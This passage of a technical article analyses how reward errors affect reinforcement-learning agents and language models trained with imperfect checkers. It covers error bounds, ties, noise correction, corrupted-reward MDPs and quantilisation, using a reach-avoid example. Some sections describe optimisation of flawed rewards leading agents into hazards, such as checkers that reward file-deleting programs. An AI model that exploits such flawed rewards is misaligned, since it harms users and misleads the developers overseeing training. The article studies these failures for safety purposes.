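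Often an engineer knows only that each training reward is within some ε of the true one. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, gives the standard argument for how far the optimal action values can then move. Let D be the largest difference between the optimal action values under the two rewards. Each action value is an immediate reward plus γ times the expected best value in the next state. The immediate rewards differ by at most ε. The best values in the next state differ by at most D, because two maxima can't be further apart than the numbers they are taken from. Therefore

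D ≤ ε + γD, which gives D ≤ ε/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.95, no optimal action value moves by more than 20ε.

The action gap then determines whether the best action can change. If action values are wrong by at most e, the best action's value can fall by e while another action's rises by e. Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, uses this to prove that the best action in a state stays best if its gap is larger than 2e. Together, the two results mean that a reward error of at most ε can't change the best action in a state where the gap exceeds 2ε/(1 − γ), or 40ε at γ = 0.95.

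When the gap is too small for this argument, the loss is still bounded. Changing each reward by at most ε changes the return of any fixed policy by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1 − γ). Moving from the true reward to the training reward therefore lowers the return of the policy that is best for the true reward by at most ε/(1 − γ). The policy that is best for the training reward does at least as well under that reward, and moving back to the true reward lowers its return by at most ε/(1 − γ). The policy learned from the wrong reward therefore loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in true value. In an undiscounted episode of at most T steps, each change is at most Tε, so the loss is at most 2Tε.

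All these limits use the largest error anywhere, so they are very loose when errors affect only a few states. For the penalty that drops from 5 to 1, ε is 4 and the limit on the loss is 160, although the best policy loses nothing.

### How much error the fork tolerates

At C = 5 the action gap is 0.394, so the general bound guarantees the long route for any ε below 0.394/40, or about 0.0098.

The fork is small enough that the exact limit can also be calculated. In the worst case, every reward on the long route is too low by ε and every reward for waiting is too high by ε. The long route then appears to be worth 0.774 − 5.3ε and waiting 20ε, so waiting looks better once ε exceeds about 0.031. The general bound is a third as large because it allows for errors that continue forever on both options, whereas the long route ends after six steps.

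At C = 1, the short route is the closer alternative in value. When the errors favour it, its apparent value is 0.76 + 1.95ε, and the agent prefers it when ε exceeds about 0.0019. The table also includes the same calculations for an undiscounted reward and a deadline of ten steps.

| Reward | Action gap | General bound on ε | Exact limit on ε | Choice that takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.95, C = 1 | 0.014 | 0.00034 | 0.0019 | Short route |
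| γ = 0.95, C = 5 | 0.394 | 0.0098 | 0.031 | Waiting |
| No discount, 10 steps, C = 1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.025 | Short route |
| No discount, 10 steps, C = 5 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.0625 | Waiting |

The effect of exceeding the error limit depends on the penalty, C. At C = 1 with discounting, the agent starts entering the hazard in 10% of episodes. At C = 5, it stops reaching the goal but still avoids the hazard. The short route can rank above the long one at C = 5 only when ε exceeds about 0.054. The probability of reaching the goal is therefore certain to stay at 1 for errors up to 0.031, and the probability of entering the hazard to stay at 0 for errors up to 0.054.

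Raising the penalty C increases the tolerance only up to a C of about 3.2. Above that, waiting is always the first alternative to replace the intended behaviour, and the penalty has no effect on the value of waiting. Raising C further still helps the agent avoid the hazard, but it no longer helps the agent reach the goal despite reward errors.

Raising the discount factor to γ = 0.99 increases the exact limit at C = 1 from 0.0019 to about 0.0090, because the long route is discounted less. At C = 5, it lowers the limit from 0.031 to the same 0.0090, because small errors that favour waiting build up over about a hundred steps instead of twenty. The ten-step deadline avoids both problems and gives the highest limit in the table for each penalty.

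### Near a tie, a tiny error can switch the route

The two routes have equal value when C is about 0.855. The action gap is then 0, so we can't use the gap argument to rule out a change in the learned behaviour, however small the reward error. Xu studies what happens to the best policy in such cases.

Xu first proves a continuity theorem. Suppose every state has exactly one best action under the true reward and under all rewards close enough to it. Then, as the training reward approaches the true one, the best action in each state approaches the true best action. When the number of actions is finite, as at the fork, the best action in a given state doesn't change once the error is small enough.

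With a tie, the result is the opposite. Suppose that actions a₁ and a₂ are both best in some state, and that the policy chooses a₁. Xu works backwards from the action values to the reward:

1. Raise the optimal value of a₂ in that state by a small amount ε, and leave the values of the other tied actions alone. Now a₂ is the only best action.
2. Calculate the reward that would produce these new values. For each state and action, this is the new action value minus γ times the expected best value in the next state.
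3. Compare this reward with the original. The first term has changed by at most ε and the second by at most γε, so no reward has changed by more than (1 + γ)ε.

Since ε can be arbitrarily small, there are rewards arbitrarily close to the original under which the agent must choose a₂. The values change by at most ε, but the policy changes abruptly. This happens even if the policy chooses at random among m tied actions with equal probability, because the same error moves (m − 1)/m of the total probability onto one of them. Xu also shows that a bonus for randomness removes the discontinuity.

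At the fork, this construction requires only one change. When C is set so that the routes tie, adding a millionth to the first reward on the short route makes that route the only best choice. The agent's value rises by just a millionth, so a designer who monitors the return would see no difference, but its hazard probability goes from 0 to 0.1.

Rewarding only the goal can create a worse tie. Xu points out that when success earns 1 and failure earns 0, very many different runs earn the same reward. In a reach-avoid task, if the goal is out of reach and the hazard carries no penalty, waiting and entering the hazard both earn 0. An arbitrarily small error can then raise the probability of entering the hazard from 0 to 1. Any penalty above 0 breaks this tie, and the larger the penalty, the larger the error needed to make the agent enter the hazard.

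It is less clear how often ties occur in practice. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) expect the best policy to change smoothly with the reward except at scattered points, where it jumps. They can construct exceptions but report that they don't see them in practice. The fork fits this description, because the best route changes at only one value of C. Xu argues that ties are common in language models, where many different sentences are equally good answers.

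Xu's own experiment suggests, but doesn't show, that a small change in reward can make the learned behaviour jump. Xu trained a model based on Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, which handles text and images, on three kinds of prompts, each with its own reward model. Two training runs differed only in a slight change to the safety reward model, and the resulting models performed very differently on several tests of safety and human values. A third run, which left out about 200 ambiguous prompts, also gave a different result. Comparing two rewards can't distinguish a jump from a steep but continuous change, and random variation between training runs may explain part of the difference.

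### From reward error to the two probabilities

The limit on the loss doesn't depend on the action gap, so we can combine it with the earlier conversion from lost return to probabilities. Suppose an undiscounted task lasts at most ten steps, the reward error is at most 0.01 per step, the penalty is 5, and some policy always reaches the goal safely. The loss δ is then at most 2 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.2, so the hazard probability is at most 0.2/6, or about 0.033, and the goal probability is at least 0.8.

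The agent does much better in the fork, where it stays on the long route because an error of 0.01 is below the exact limit of 0.0625. But other ten-step tasks come arbitrarily close to each of these limits. For example, suppose a safe route and a risky one both take ten steps, and the risky one enters the hazard with a probability just under 0.033 and otherwise reaches the goal. The risky route's true value is almost 0.2 lower. Errors of 0.01 per step against the safe route and in favour of the risky one add up to 0.2, which is enough to make the agent take the risky route.

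Guaranteeing a hazard probability of at most 0.001 in this task requires an error per step of at most 0.001 × 6/20, or 0.0003. With 1,000 steps instead of ten, the limit is 0.000003.

The upper bound on the hazard probability shrinks to 0 as the error does. With an undiscounted reward, a small enough error therefore can't make the hazard probability large, provided that some policy always reaches the goal safely.

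The sudden jump in hazard probability returns when the safe route sometimes fails to reach the goal. Suppose the agent on the long route gets stuck in 20% of episodes but never enters the hazard. The long route's undiscounted value is then 0.8, the same as the short route's at C = 1. An arbitrarily small error can switch the agent to the short route and raise the hazard probability from 0 to 0.1, exactly the limit given by the conversion formula when δ is 0. Raising the penalty to 5 separates the routes again, with values of 0.8 for the long route and 0.4 for the short one.

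### When the agent doesn't find the best policy

All these guarantees apply to the true optimum, which neural networks usually don't reach. Xu makes this point about PPO, a widely used training algorithm that improves a policy in small steps based on random batches of experience. The randomness of the batches acts as a further, continual perturbation.

If training is imperfect but the learned policy's training return is within κ of the best possible, its true loss is at most 2Tε + κ. In the ten-step example, κ = 0.1 raises the limit on the hazard probability from 0.033 to 0.05 and lowers the guaranteed goal probability from 0.8 to 0.7.

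Nobody usually knows κ for a large network, because that would require knowing the best possible training return. For this kind of reward, the agent's own training return can take its place. If the final policy's expected training return is J, its true return is at least J − Tε. The same algebra as before then gives

H ≤ (1 − J + Tε) / (1 + C) and G ≥ J − Tε

With J = 0.95 in the ten-step example, the hazard probability is at most 0.025 and the goal probability is at least 0.85. These limits hold however the agent found its policy, but they depend on a reliable value for ε.

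The action-gap argument is harder to repair because a network's own errors in the action values add to those from the reward. At C = 5 and γ = 0.95, a reward error of 0.03 is just within the exact limit, but it can reduce the apparent gap between the long route and waiting to about 0.015. If the network then underestimates the long route and overestimates waiting by 0.0075 each, the agent waits. Without the reward error, the network's values would need errors of nearly 0.2 to change the agent's choice. A network also uses the same parameters for many states, so a wrong reward in one state can change the action values in others where the reward is correct.

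The assumption about ε can fail when the reward comes from a learned reward model. Developers usually measure such a model's average error on a dataset, but these limits depend on the largest error in any state the agent could visit. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model with a low average error can still produce a policy with a large loss, mainly because the agent moves to states that were rare in the data.

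The fork shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the data contain 999 episodes on the long route and one on the short route, and the reward model overestimates the first reward on the short route by 0.5. Its average error is about 0.00008 per step, far below the 0.0098 that would be safe everywhere. But at C = 5 the short route is worth 0.88 under the reward model, and an agent that maximises the model's reward enters the hazard in 10% of episodes.

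Incomplete training can also be better than complete training. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that, in a wide range of environments, optimising a wrong reward beyond some point often lowers the true return, and it proposes a rule for stopping before that point. This would happen with an offset of 0.06 per step at the fork. Waiting is then the best policy for the training reward, but only when rewards more than 46 steps ahead are counted. An agent whose estimate of waiting covers only the first 40 steps still takes the long route and always reaches the goal. With more training, the estimate grows and the agent stops moving.

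## Random noise in the reward

The limits in the previous section assume that every reward error points in the most harmful direction. Random errors vary in direction from step to step, so an agent that averages over many episodes can cancel much of their effect. How much it can cancel depends on whether the errors average to zero and on how the agent averages.

### Noise that averages to zero

Suppose a sensor adds a random number to each reward, and that number has mean 0 for every state, action and next state. A policy's value is a sum of expected rewards, so the noise doesn't change it, however large the noise is. The action gaps and the best policy therefore stay the same too.

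Random noise in the reward slows learning. The number of tries an agent needs to tell two actions apart grows roughly with the variance of their returns divided by the square of the action gap. Without noise, the agent at the fork with C = 1 needs about 1,700 tries of the short route to reduce the chance of ranking the routes wrongly to one in six. If the sensor adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the final reward, the long route's estimate becomes uncertain too, and the agent needs about 9,600 tries of each route. About 960 of those trips end in the hazard, instead of 170. At C = 5, where the gap is large, the number of tries rises only from 19 to about 29.

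These figures assume that the agent gives equal weight to every reward it has seen. Q-learning does this only if the step size α shrinks over time. With a fixed step size, recent rewards count most, and the variance of the estimate never falls below α/(2 − α) times the variance of a single reward. For α = 0.125 that fraction is 1/15, so after a million episodes the estimate is still as noisy as a plain average of 15 rewards.

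### Noise that depends on the outcome

Noise has a lasting effect when its mean differs between outcomes. Suppose the sensor at the fork reports the goal correctly but flips the sign of the hazard penalty with probability q. The average reported reward for entering the hazard is then

−C(1 − q) + Cq = −C(1 − 2q)

The agent therefore learns as if the penalty were C(1 − 2q). The long route is best only while the penalty exceeds about 0.855, so the agent stops learning to take it once q exceeds about 0.41 at C = 5, or about 0.07 at C = 1. Beyond these points, more training makes the agent more certain of the wrong route, and it enters the hazard in 10% of episodes.

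If the sensor also flips the goal reward with the same probability, q, every average reward is multiplied by 1 − 2q, and the long route stays best for any q below 0.5. Adding this noise at the goal restores the right choice of route, but it slows learning because the gap between the routes' average rewards is smaller.

Noise on ordinary steps also matters. If a sensor reports only 0 or 1 and is wrong with probability e, its errors act like the constant offset in the previous section, even though it is equally likely to misreport either value. At the fork, waiting forever becomes the best choice once e exceeds about 0.048.

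### Correcting the reward with a confusion matrix

An engineer who knows how often the sensor misreports each value can remove the bias. Wang and colleagues describe the sensor with a confusion matrix, in which each row gives, for one true reward, the probabilities of the values the sensor may report. They replace each reported value with a surrogate reward, chosen so that the surrogates average to the true reward. If **C** is the confusion matrix and R is the column vector of possible rewards, the surrogates are **C**⁻¹R, provided **C** is invertible.

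Take a sensor that misreports +1 as −1 10% of the time and −1 as +1 30% of the time. The surrogates x (for a report of +1) and y (for a report of −1) have to satisfy

0.9x + 0.1y = 1 and 0.3x + 0.7y = −1

The solution is x = 1.33 and y = −2. When the true reward is +1, the surrogate averages 0.9 × 1.33 − 0.1 × 2 = 1. When the true reward is −1, it averages 0.3 × 1.33 − 0.7 × 2 = −1.

At the fork with C = 1, this correction changes the agent's choice. Without it, the goal appears to be worth 0.8 and the hazard −0.4. The short route then has a value of 0.646 and the long one 0.619, so the agent takes the short route. The surrogates restore the true values, and the long route is best again.

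With two reward values, the correction subtracts a constant and rescales. Here the surrogate is (reported reward − 0.2) / 0.6. The divisor is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, and it equals the determinant of the confusion matrix. Dividing by it enlarges the noise along with the signal, so the correction removes the bias but makes the routes no easier to tell apart. The next table shows the effect at the fork with C = 1 when the sensor misreports +1 and −1 equally often and reads 0 correctly. The last column is again based on a one-in-six chance of a wrong ranking.

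| Error rate for each value | Surrogates | Variance from misreporting | Tries of each route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±1.25 | 0.56 | 6,200 |
| 0.3 | ±2.5 | 5.25 | 43,000 |
| 0.4 | ±5 | 24 | 191,000 |
| 0.45 | ±10 | 99 | 784,000 |

At an error rate of 0.4, the agent enters the hazard about 19,000 times before learning to avoid it. When the two error rates add up to 1, both true reward values produce the same mix of reported values, so no correction is possible.

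Wang and colleagues prove the same dependence in general. Their bound on the number of samples is the usual one for a version of Q-learning, divided by the square of the confusion matrix's determinant. For the sensor with error rates of 10% and 30%, this increases the bound by a factor of about 2.8. The proof assumes that the confusion matrix is known and that the algorithm can sample any action in any state, so it doesn't count the hazards a real agent would enter while collecting samples. It also bounds only the lost value, not the hazard probability.

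### Estimating the error rates

Engineers rarely know the confusion matrix, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from the rewards the agent records for each state and action. They treat the most common reward as the true one and use the share of other rewards as the error rates. They restrict this method to tasks where each state and action always has the same true reward, because otherwise the agent can't distinguish a varying reward from a faulty sensor.

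A reach-avoid task often breaks this condition. At the fork with C = 1 and a perfect sensor, the last step of the short route pays +1 nine times in ten and −1 otherwise. The result of the vote is +1, so every hazard is treated as a misreport. If nearly all the data come from this route, the estimated error rate for +1 is 10%, and the surrogate for +1 rises to 1.22 while that for −1 stays at −1. The short route then appears to be worth 0.95 and the long route 0.946, so the correction makes the agent prefer the hazardous route even though the sensor was never wrong. Taking a separate vote for each next state would prevent this.

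In the experiments, the method worked well on tasks that meet the condition, such as CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns +1 per step for up to 200 steps. The experimenters replaced this reward with −1 at a chosen rate. At a rate of 0.7, the reported reward averages −0.4 per step, so an agent that maximises it should let the pole fall at once. Q-learning scored 56.6 with the noisy reward, 177.6 with surrogate rewards computed from the known matrix, and 172.1 with those from the estimated matrix. The last score is hard to reconcile with the voting rule, since most reports at that rate are wrong.

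CartPole also shows that an average score reveals little about how often a hazard occurs. If falling is the hazard, a mean of 177.6 out of 200 is consistent with anywhere from 11% to 100% of episodes ending early.

On five Atari video games, surrogate rewards computed from the estimated matrix raised PPO's score by an average of 84.6% at a noise level of 0.1 and 80.8% at 0.3. The gains were uneven, and on Seaquest the score fell from 409 to 262 at the 0.3 level. Each result comes from only three training runs.

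### Learning the noise with a network

Taking a separate vote for each state and action is impractical when a robot never visits exactly the same state twice. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, train a neural network instead. They divide the range of rewards into intervals, and the network predicts the probability that the reported reward falls in each interval, given the state, action and next state. The method treats the most probable interval as the true one and shifts the reported reward into it. The network generalizes across similar states, and the method works with continuous rewards and doesn't need the confusion matrix in advance.

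Using the most common report instead of the average works much better for hazards. If the sensor flips the sign of the fork's penalty of 1 with probability 0.3, the average penalty is only 0.4, and an uncorrected agent takes the short route. But −1 is still the most common report at the hazard, so a network that predicts it correctly restores the full penalty. Training the network requires enough visits to the hazard for most reports to be right. A 95% chance of this takes about 15 visits at a flip rate of 0.3 and about 270 at 0.45. With two reward values, the method must fail at flip rates above 0.5. It can tolerate a higher error rate when rewards are divided into many intervals, because the wrong reports are spread among them and the true interval may still be the most common with only 30% of reports.

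Chen and colleagues ran tests on four simulated robots, using three different numbers of intervals and four noise levels from 0.1 to 0.7. A more general version of the method, which also estimates the number of intervals and the range of rewards, came within 5% of the best score in 44 of these 48 settings. The best earlier method that also needs no prior information did so in 12. Under zero-mean Gaussian noise, unmodified PPO did almost as well as the new method on all four robots, as expected from the argument about averages.

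All these scores are returns. The general version excludes outliers by setting the lowest reward at the first percentile of recent reports, which could be dangerous in a task with rare hazards. At the fork, an agent that explores in 30% of episodes enters the hazard in 1% of them, so at most about 0.2% of its rewards are hazard penalties. These penalties fall below the first percentile, so the estimated range would start at 0. If the method then counts each penalty in the nearest interval, the agent learns that entering the hazard barely lowers its reward.

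### A grid-world test of reaching the goal

*Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* describes the experiment that comes closest to testing whether an agent still reaches its goal. The researchers generated 50 random 20×20 grids with obstacles and placed the goals 20 to 25 steps from the start. Reaching a goal gave the agent a reward of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. One move in ten went in a wrong direction, and an episode lasted at most 500 steps. The agent learned with SARSA, using a fixed learning rate of 0.125 and a discount factor of 0.95. Whenever it reached a goal, an adversary flipped the sign of the reward with probability p. These random flips amount to noise, which is an easier problem than an attacker who chooses where to alter rewards.

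In the main experiment, the agent first learned a good policy for 1,000 episodes, and then the flips began. Below a flip rate of p = 0.5, the average goal reward stays positive and all goal rewards shrink by the same factor, so the best policy doesn't change. But the learned policies failed at much lower rates. At p = 0.3, every agent got worse within a few episodes, and an agent that never explored lost its policy completely. Agents that explored a little at random recovered part of their performance, but agents that used softmax, a rule that chooses better-rated actions more often, did not. Above p = 0.4, all agents lost their learned policies.

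The researchers attribute most of the damage to consecutive flips, and a short calculation shows why these matter so much with a fixed step size. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, each flipped reward changes the estimated value Q of the last move before the goal to 0.875Q − 0.125. If Q starts at its long-run average of 1 − 2p, a few flips in a row push it below 0, the value of moves that lead nowhere.

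| Flip probability p | Average goal reward | Flips in a row that make Q negative | Average arrivals before such a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 5 | 111,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 4 | 780 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 3 | 51 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 9 |

Mixed sequences of flipped and correct rewards can also make Q negative, so the real waiting times are somewhat shorter. Once Q is negative, an agent that doesn't explore avoids the goal, so it receives no more goal rewards and Q stays negative. A shrinking step size, which the convergence proof of Wang and colleagues requires, would make such sequences less and less likely to turn Q negative.

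A second experiment fits this explanation. The agent began with only random moves and steadily reduced its exploration to 0 over 5,000 episodes, with reward flips present from the start. Below p = 0.3, it did almost as well as without noise, because random moves kept bringing it back to the goal. At 0.3 and 0.4, its policy got worse as exploration decreased. At 0.5 and above, it performed poorly throughout.

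The obstacles in these grids only block movement, so the study measures only goal-reaching. The same mechanism affects hazard avoidance differently. An agent that wrongly rates a goal as bad stays away from it and never discovers the error. If it wrongly rates a hazardous route as good, it keeps taking that route and entering the hazard until a penalty corrects the estimate.

At the fork, this can happen even with a perfect sensor. Suppose C = 5 and the agent updates its estimate of each route's return with a step size of 0.125. Nine safe trips in a row raise the short route's estimate from 0.38 to above the long route's 0.774, and the probability that any nine trips are all safe is 0.39. Sign flips make it worse. If the sensor flips the sign of one hazard penalty in five, the short route's average estimate is 0.57, and a single flipped penalty raises it to about 1.09.

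### Language models trained with imperfect checkers

Developers train language models to reason by having a model write several answers to each question. A checker accepts or rejects each answer, giving it a reward of 1 or 0. The most common algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the question's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, then makes the answers that scored above average more likely. A checker makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong answer and a false negative when it rejects a correct one.

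Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse what random errors do to this training. Correct answers earn 1 minus the false-negative rate on average, and wrong answers earn the false-positive rate. The difference is

J = 1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate

This is the determinant in the two-value case of Wang and colleagues, as Gupta and Joshi point out. If p is now the share of wrong answers, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the reported rewards, then in the simplest model

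dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

When J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards 0. When J is 0, the share drifts, and when J is negative, it grows until wrong answers dominate. As long as J stays positive, noise would therefore affect only the speed of learning.

The formula also suggests that false positives slow learning more than false negatives at the start. Suppose 85% of answers are wrong and J is 0.3. If all the reward errors are false negatives, σ is about 0.21. If all are false positives, σ is about 0.44, and learning is half as fast as with false negatives. Rad and colleagues ran experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming tasks. According to the figures in Gupta and Joshi, accuracy at J = 0.3 reached 16.0% with mostly false negatives and 14.6% with mostly false positives, compared with 20.8% without noise.

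In this model, false negatives slow learning most late in training. The share of wrong answers eventually falls as 1/t² with perfect rewards, where t is training time, but only as 1/t if there are any false negatives. Reducing the remaining errors to a hundredth then takes a hundred times as long instead of ten times. So even if the final outcome is the same in theory, a run of ordinary length can end well short of it.

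*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests whether more computation closes the gap by training two small Qwen models on school mathematics, with errors injected into the reward, and varying the number of answers per question. The gap in accuracy persisted even with many more answers. This counts against the practical promise that computation can replace accurate checking. But generating more answers per question isn't the same as training for longer, so these experiments don't test the theory's claim about the limit.

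### How much checker noise is tolerable

Published estimates of how much noise learning can tolerate range from almost none to 70%, partly because researchers define noise differently. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that flipped the rewards for 40% of questions. A Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without noise. A Llama model's performance collapsed at 30% noise, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

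In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and measured the share of unit tests its programs passed on 90 others. When they flipped the results for a whole group of answers at once, the score stayed within 1 percentage point of the noise-free score of 0.890 for noise rates up to 20%, and fell by 2.0 points at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20% noise, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. From 40% noise, the score dropped sharply.

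Flipping the rewards of individual answers reduced performance more than flipping those of whole groups. At a noise rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with individual flips and 0.891 with group flips, compared with 0.900 without noise. Plesner and colleagues explain that a group flip exactly reverses that group's update. At a noise rate of p, the average update is therefore 1 − 2p times the correct one, so it still points in the right direction when p is below 50%. Individual flips scramble the ranking within a group, and dividing by the group's standard deviation then distorts the average update. Most of these comparisons use one or two training runs.

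The noise in both experiments was random, whereas a wrong answer key produces the same errors every time, so averaging can't remove them. On a question with a wrong key, the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts one particular wrong answer, which makes J negative for that question. A dataset with 10% wrong keys is therefore not equivalent to a checker with J = 0.9 on every question.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) re-examines an earlier report that a Qwen model learned mathematics almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong keys in that dataset were right. After they removed these, the model trained only on wrong keys scored 8.5 to 10 percentage points lower than with clean data. With 10% wrong keys in a mixture, it already scored 1.5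 points lower, and they found no threshold below which wrong keys were harmless. The wrong keys came from the model's own mistakes, so the model could match them easily and earned more than twice as much reward as on clean data.

Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected the 62% that needed changes. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

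*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reaches a milder conclusion with a similar kind of error, in which the wrong key is the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% wrong keys, most models scored close to the clean result. Qwen tolerated 70% on mathematics and science questions, but Llama got worse at 50%, as did Qwen on graph problems. Some of this disagreement is about wording, since a loss of one or two points can be described as "close" or as damage. But the effect also depends on the model and subject, so any single threshold is unreliable.

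The choice of model and test may also make noise look harmless. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which purely random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a popular mathematics test by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. One proposed explanation is that the test was already in the model's training data. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a model, 44 use Qwen.

### Corrections for checkers

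Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, apply the surrogate reward to language models. For a reward of 0 or 1, the surrogate is again the reported reward, shifted and rescaled, and GRPO's normalisation cancels both changes. Developers therefore have to apply the correction after the normalisation, as Gupta and Joshi note. A second correction by Cai and colleagues needs only the false-negative rate, which the developer can estimate by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small second checker. When the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, this second correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

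Neither correction is well suited to wrong answer keys. A confusion matrix needs a fixed list of values, and *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that an open-ended question has no fixed list of possible wrong answers. Zhu and Kang tested the second correction with the true noise rates, and it still did no better than ordinary training when half the keys were wrong.

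All these studies measure accuracy, which corresponds to the goal probability, and none includes a hazard. Some wrong answers can be hazardous, such as a program that passes its tests but deletes the user's files, and an average error rate can hide how often these are rewarded. Suppose a checker accepts 85% of correct answers, 5% of harmless wrong ones and 90% of hazardous ones, and 1% of wrong answers are hazardous. J is then about 0.79, which looks excellent. But the checker accepts hazardous answers more often than correct ones, so training that favours whatever earns the most reward eventually favours hazardous answers.

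*Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse* provides evidence for this kind of failure in arithmetic tasks. Checkers that consistently rejected certain correct answers had much the same effect as random noise, but consistently rewarding certain wrong answers could be far worse. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of these experiments, a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

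## Biased, corrupted and deliberately altered rewards

An error that recurs every time the agent visits the same state doesn't average out, and even a small one can keep the agent from its goal. Suppose that, at the fork, a faulty sensor reports a reward of w for each step of waiting but is otherwise correct. Waiting forever then appears to be worth 20w, while the long route is still worth 0.774. Once w exceeds about 0.039, the best policy for the training reward is to wait, and the probability of reaching the goal falls from 1 to 0.

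The false reward is only 4% of the reward for the goal, but it outweighs the goal reward because it keeps adding up, as a constant offset does. A one-off error has to be much larger to change the agent's choice. At C = 5, the agent takes the short route only if a false bonus on its first step exceeds 0.394, about ten times the repeated false reward.

An error in the reward at the hazard threatens safety more directly. If a collision breaks the sensor, so that the agent receives a reward of 0 instead of −5 at the hazard, the short route appears to be worth 0.855. The agent then takes that route and enters the hazard in 10% of episodes.

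### Errors that no amount of learning removes

In the corrupt-reward MDP of Everitt and colleagues, the corruption is a fixed property of each state, so a shower that gives a false maximum reading gives it on every visit. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent knows only that its environment belongs to some class, and its worst-case regret is its largest regret in any environment of that class.

Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that, in the class of environments containing every possible true reward and every possible corruption, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each environment with another in which each state's true reward r is replaced by 1 − r, and the corruption function is chosen so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. The agent therefore behaves identically in both, and its two true returns over t steps add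 up to t, so a higher return in one environment means an equally lower return in the other.

The theorem concerns return, but the same argument works for hazards. Suppose there are two final states, the first with an observed reward of 1 and the second with an observed reward of 0. In one environment these rewards are correct and the second state is the hazard. In its mirror image the observed rewards are the same, but the first state is the hazard. An agent that goes to the first state with probability p, and otherwise to the second, reaches the hazard with probability 1 − p in the original environment and p in the mirror image. Whatever the agent does, the larger of these probabilities is at least 0.5.

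A guarantee therefore needs an assumption about the corruption. Everitt and colleagues limit the number of corrupt states rather than the size of each error, because a corrupt state may show a reward of 1 when its true reward is 0. The designer certifies some states as uncorrupted, and at most q of the uncertified states are corrupt. The paper also defines an easy environment, in which the agent can travel between any two states and stay in any state, and in which high rewards are common. This last condition means that for any δ, at most a fraction δ of the uncertified states have a true reward below δ.

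Even under these assumptions, an agent that reasons about the corruption can do badly. Everitt and colleagues consider a Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence and maximises expected true reward. With 100 states not guaranteed to be uncorrupted, of which at most two are corrupt, its regret can approach 0.99 per step, where the maximum is 1. After visiting every state, the agent settles on the one whose observed reward best indicates a high true reward. In at least one environment that meets the assumptions, that state is corrupt, and revisiting it only repeats the false reading.

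The agent needs a way to learn about a state's reward while in another state. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask a person how valuable it is to stand in the shower, or learn this from stories about how people live. The agent can find a state's true reward if it can check it from a state known to give correct reports, or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q reports are wrong and all the correct ones agree, so a majority vote gives the true value. Everitt and colleagues prove that regret per step then falls to 0. Watching a person act is less reliable, because the agent sees only what the person does in the agent's current situation, where a fault can distort the observation.

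Decoupled feedback is attractive for avoiding hazards because the agent can learn that a state is dangerous without entering it. The theorem doesn't establish this benefit, though, because it guarantees only long-run return. In its proof, the agent moves at random until it has collected every report from every state. For a 25-cell grid with five actions and opposite corners eight moves apart, the bound on how long this takes is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps. The theorem also assumes that the agent can travel between any two states, which excludes hazards the agent can't recover from, such as a collision that ends the episode.

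### Quantilisation

Without a second source of information, an agent can still reduce its exposure to corrupt states by picking at random among all options that look good enough, instead of always choosing the one that looks best. Everitt and colleagues call such an agent quantilising and take the idea from Jessica Taylor. In their simple version, the agent explores until it has seen every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

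The bound takes only a few steps to derive. Let N be the number of states, of which at most q are corrupt. In an easy environment, at least (1 − δ)N states qualify, so the agent picks a corrupt one with probability at most q/[(1 − δ)N]. Otherwise it receives a true reward of at least δ per step. Its average true reward is therefore at least

δ × (1 − q/[(1 − δ)N])

This is largest when δ = 1 − √(q/N), which gives a regret of at most 1 − (1 − √(q/N))² per step. If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06.

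The theorem concerns return, but its proof also gives an upper bound on the probability that the agent settles in a corrupt state. If the corrupt states are hazards whose observed rewards make them look like goals, the same bound applies to the probability that the agent is in a hazard after exploration. The table shows both bounds when 0.1% of states are corrupt.

| Threshold δ | Chance of settling in a corrupt state at most | Average true reward at least |
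|---|---|---|
| 0.968 | 3.2% | 0.938 |
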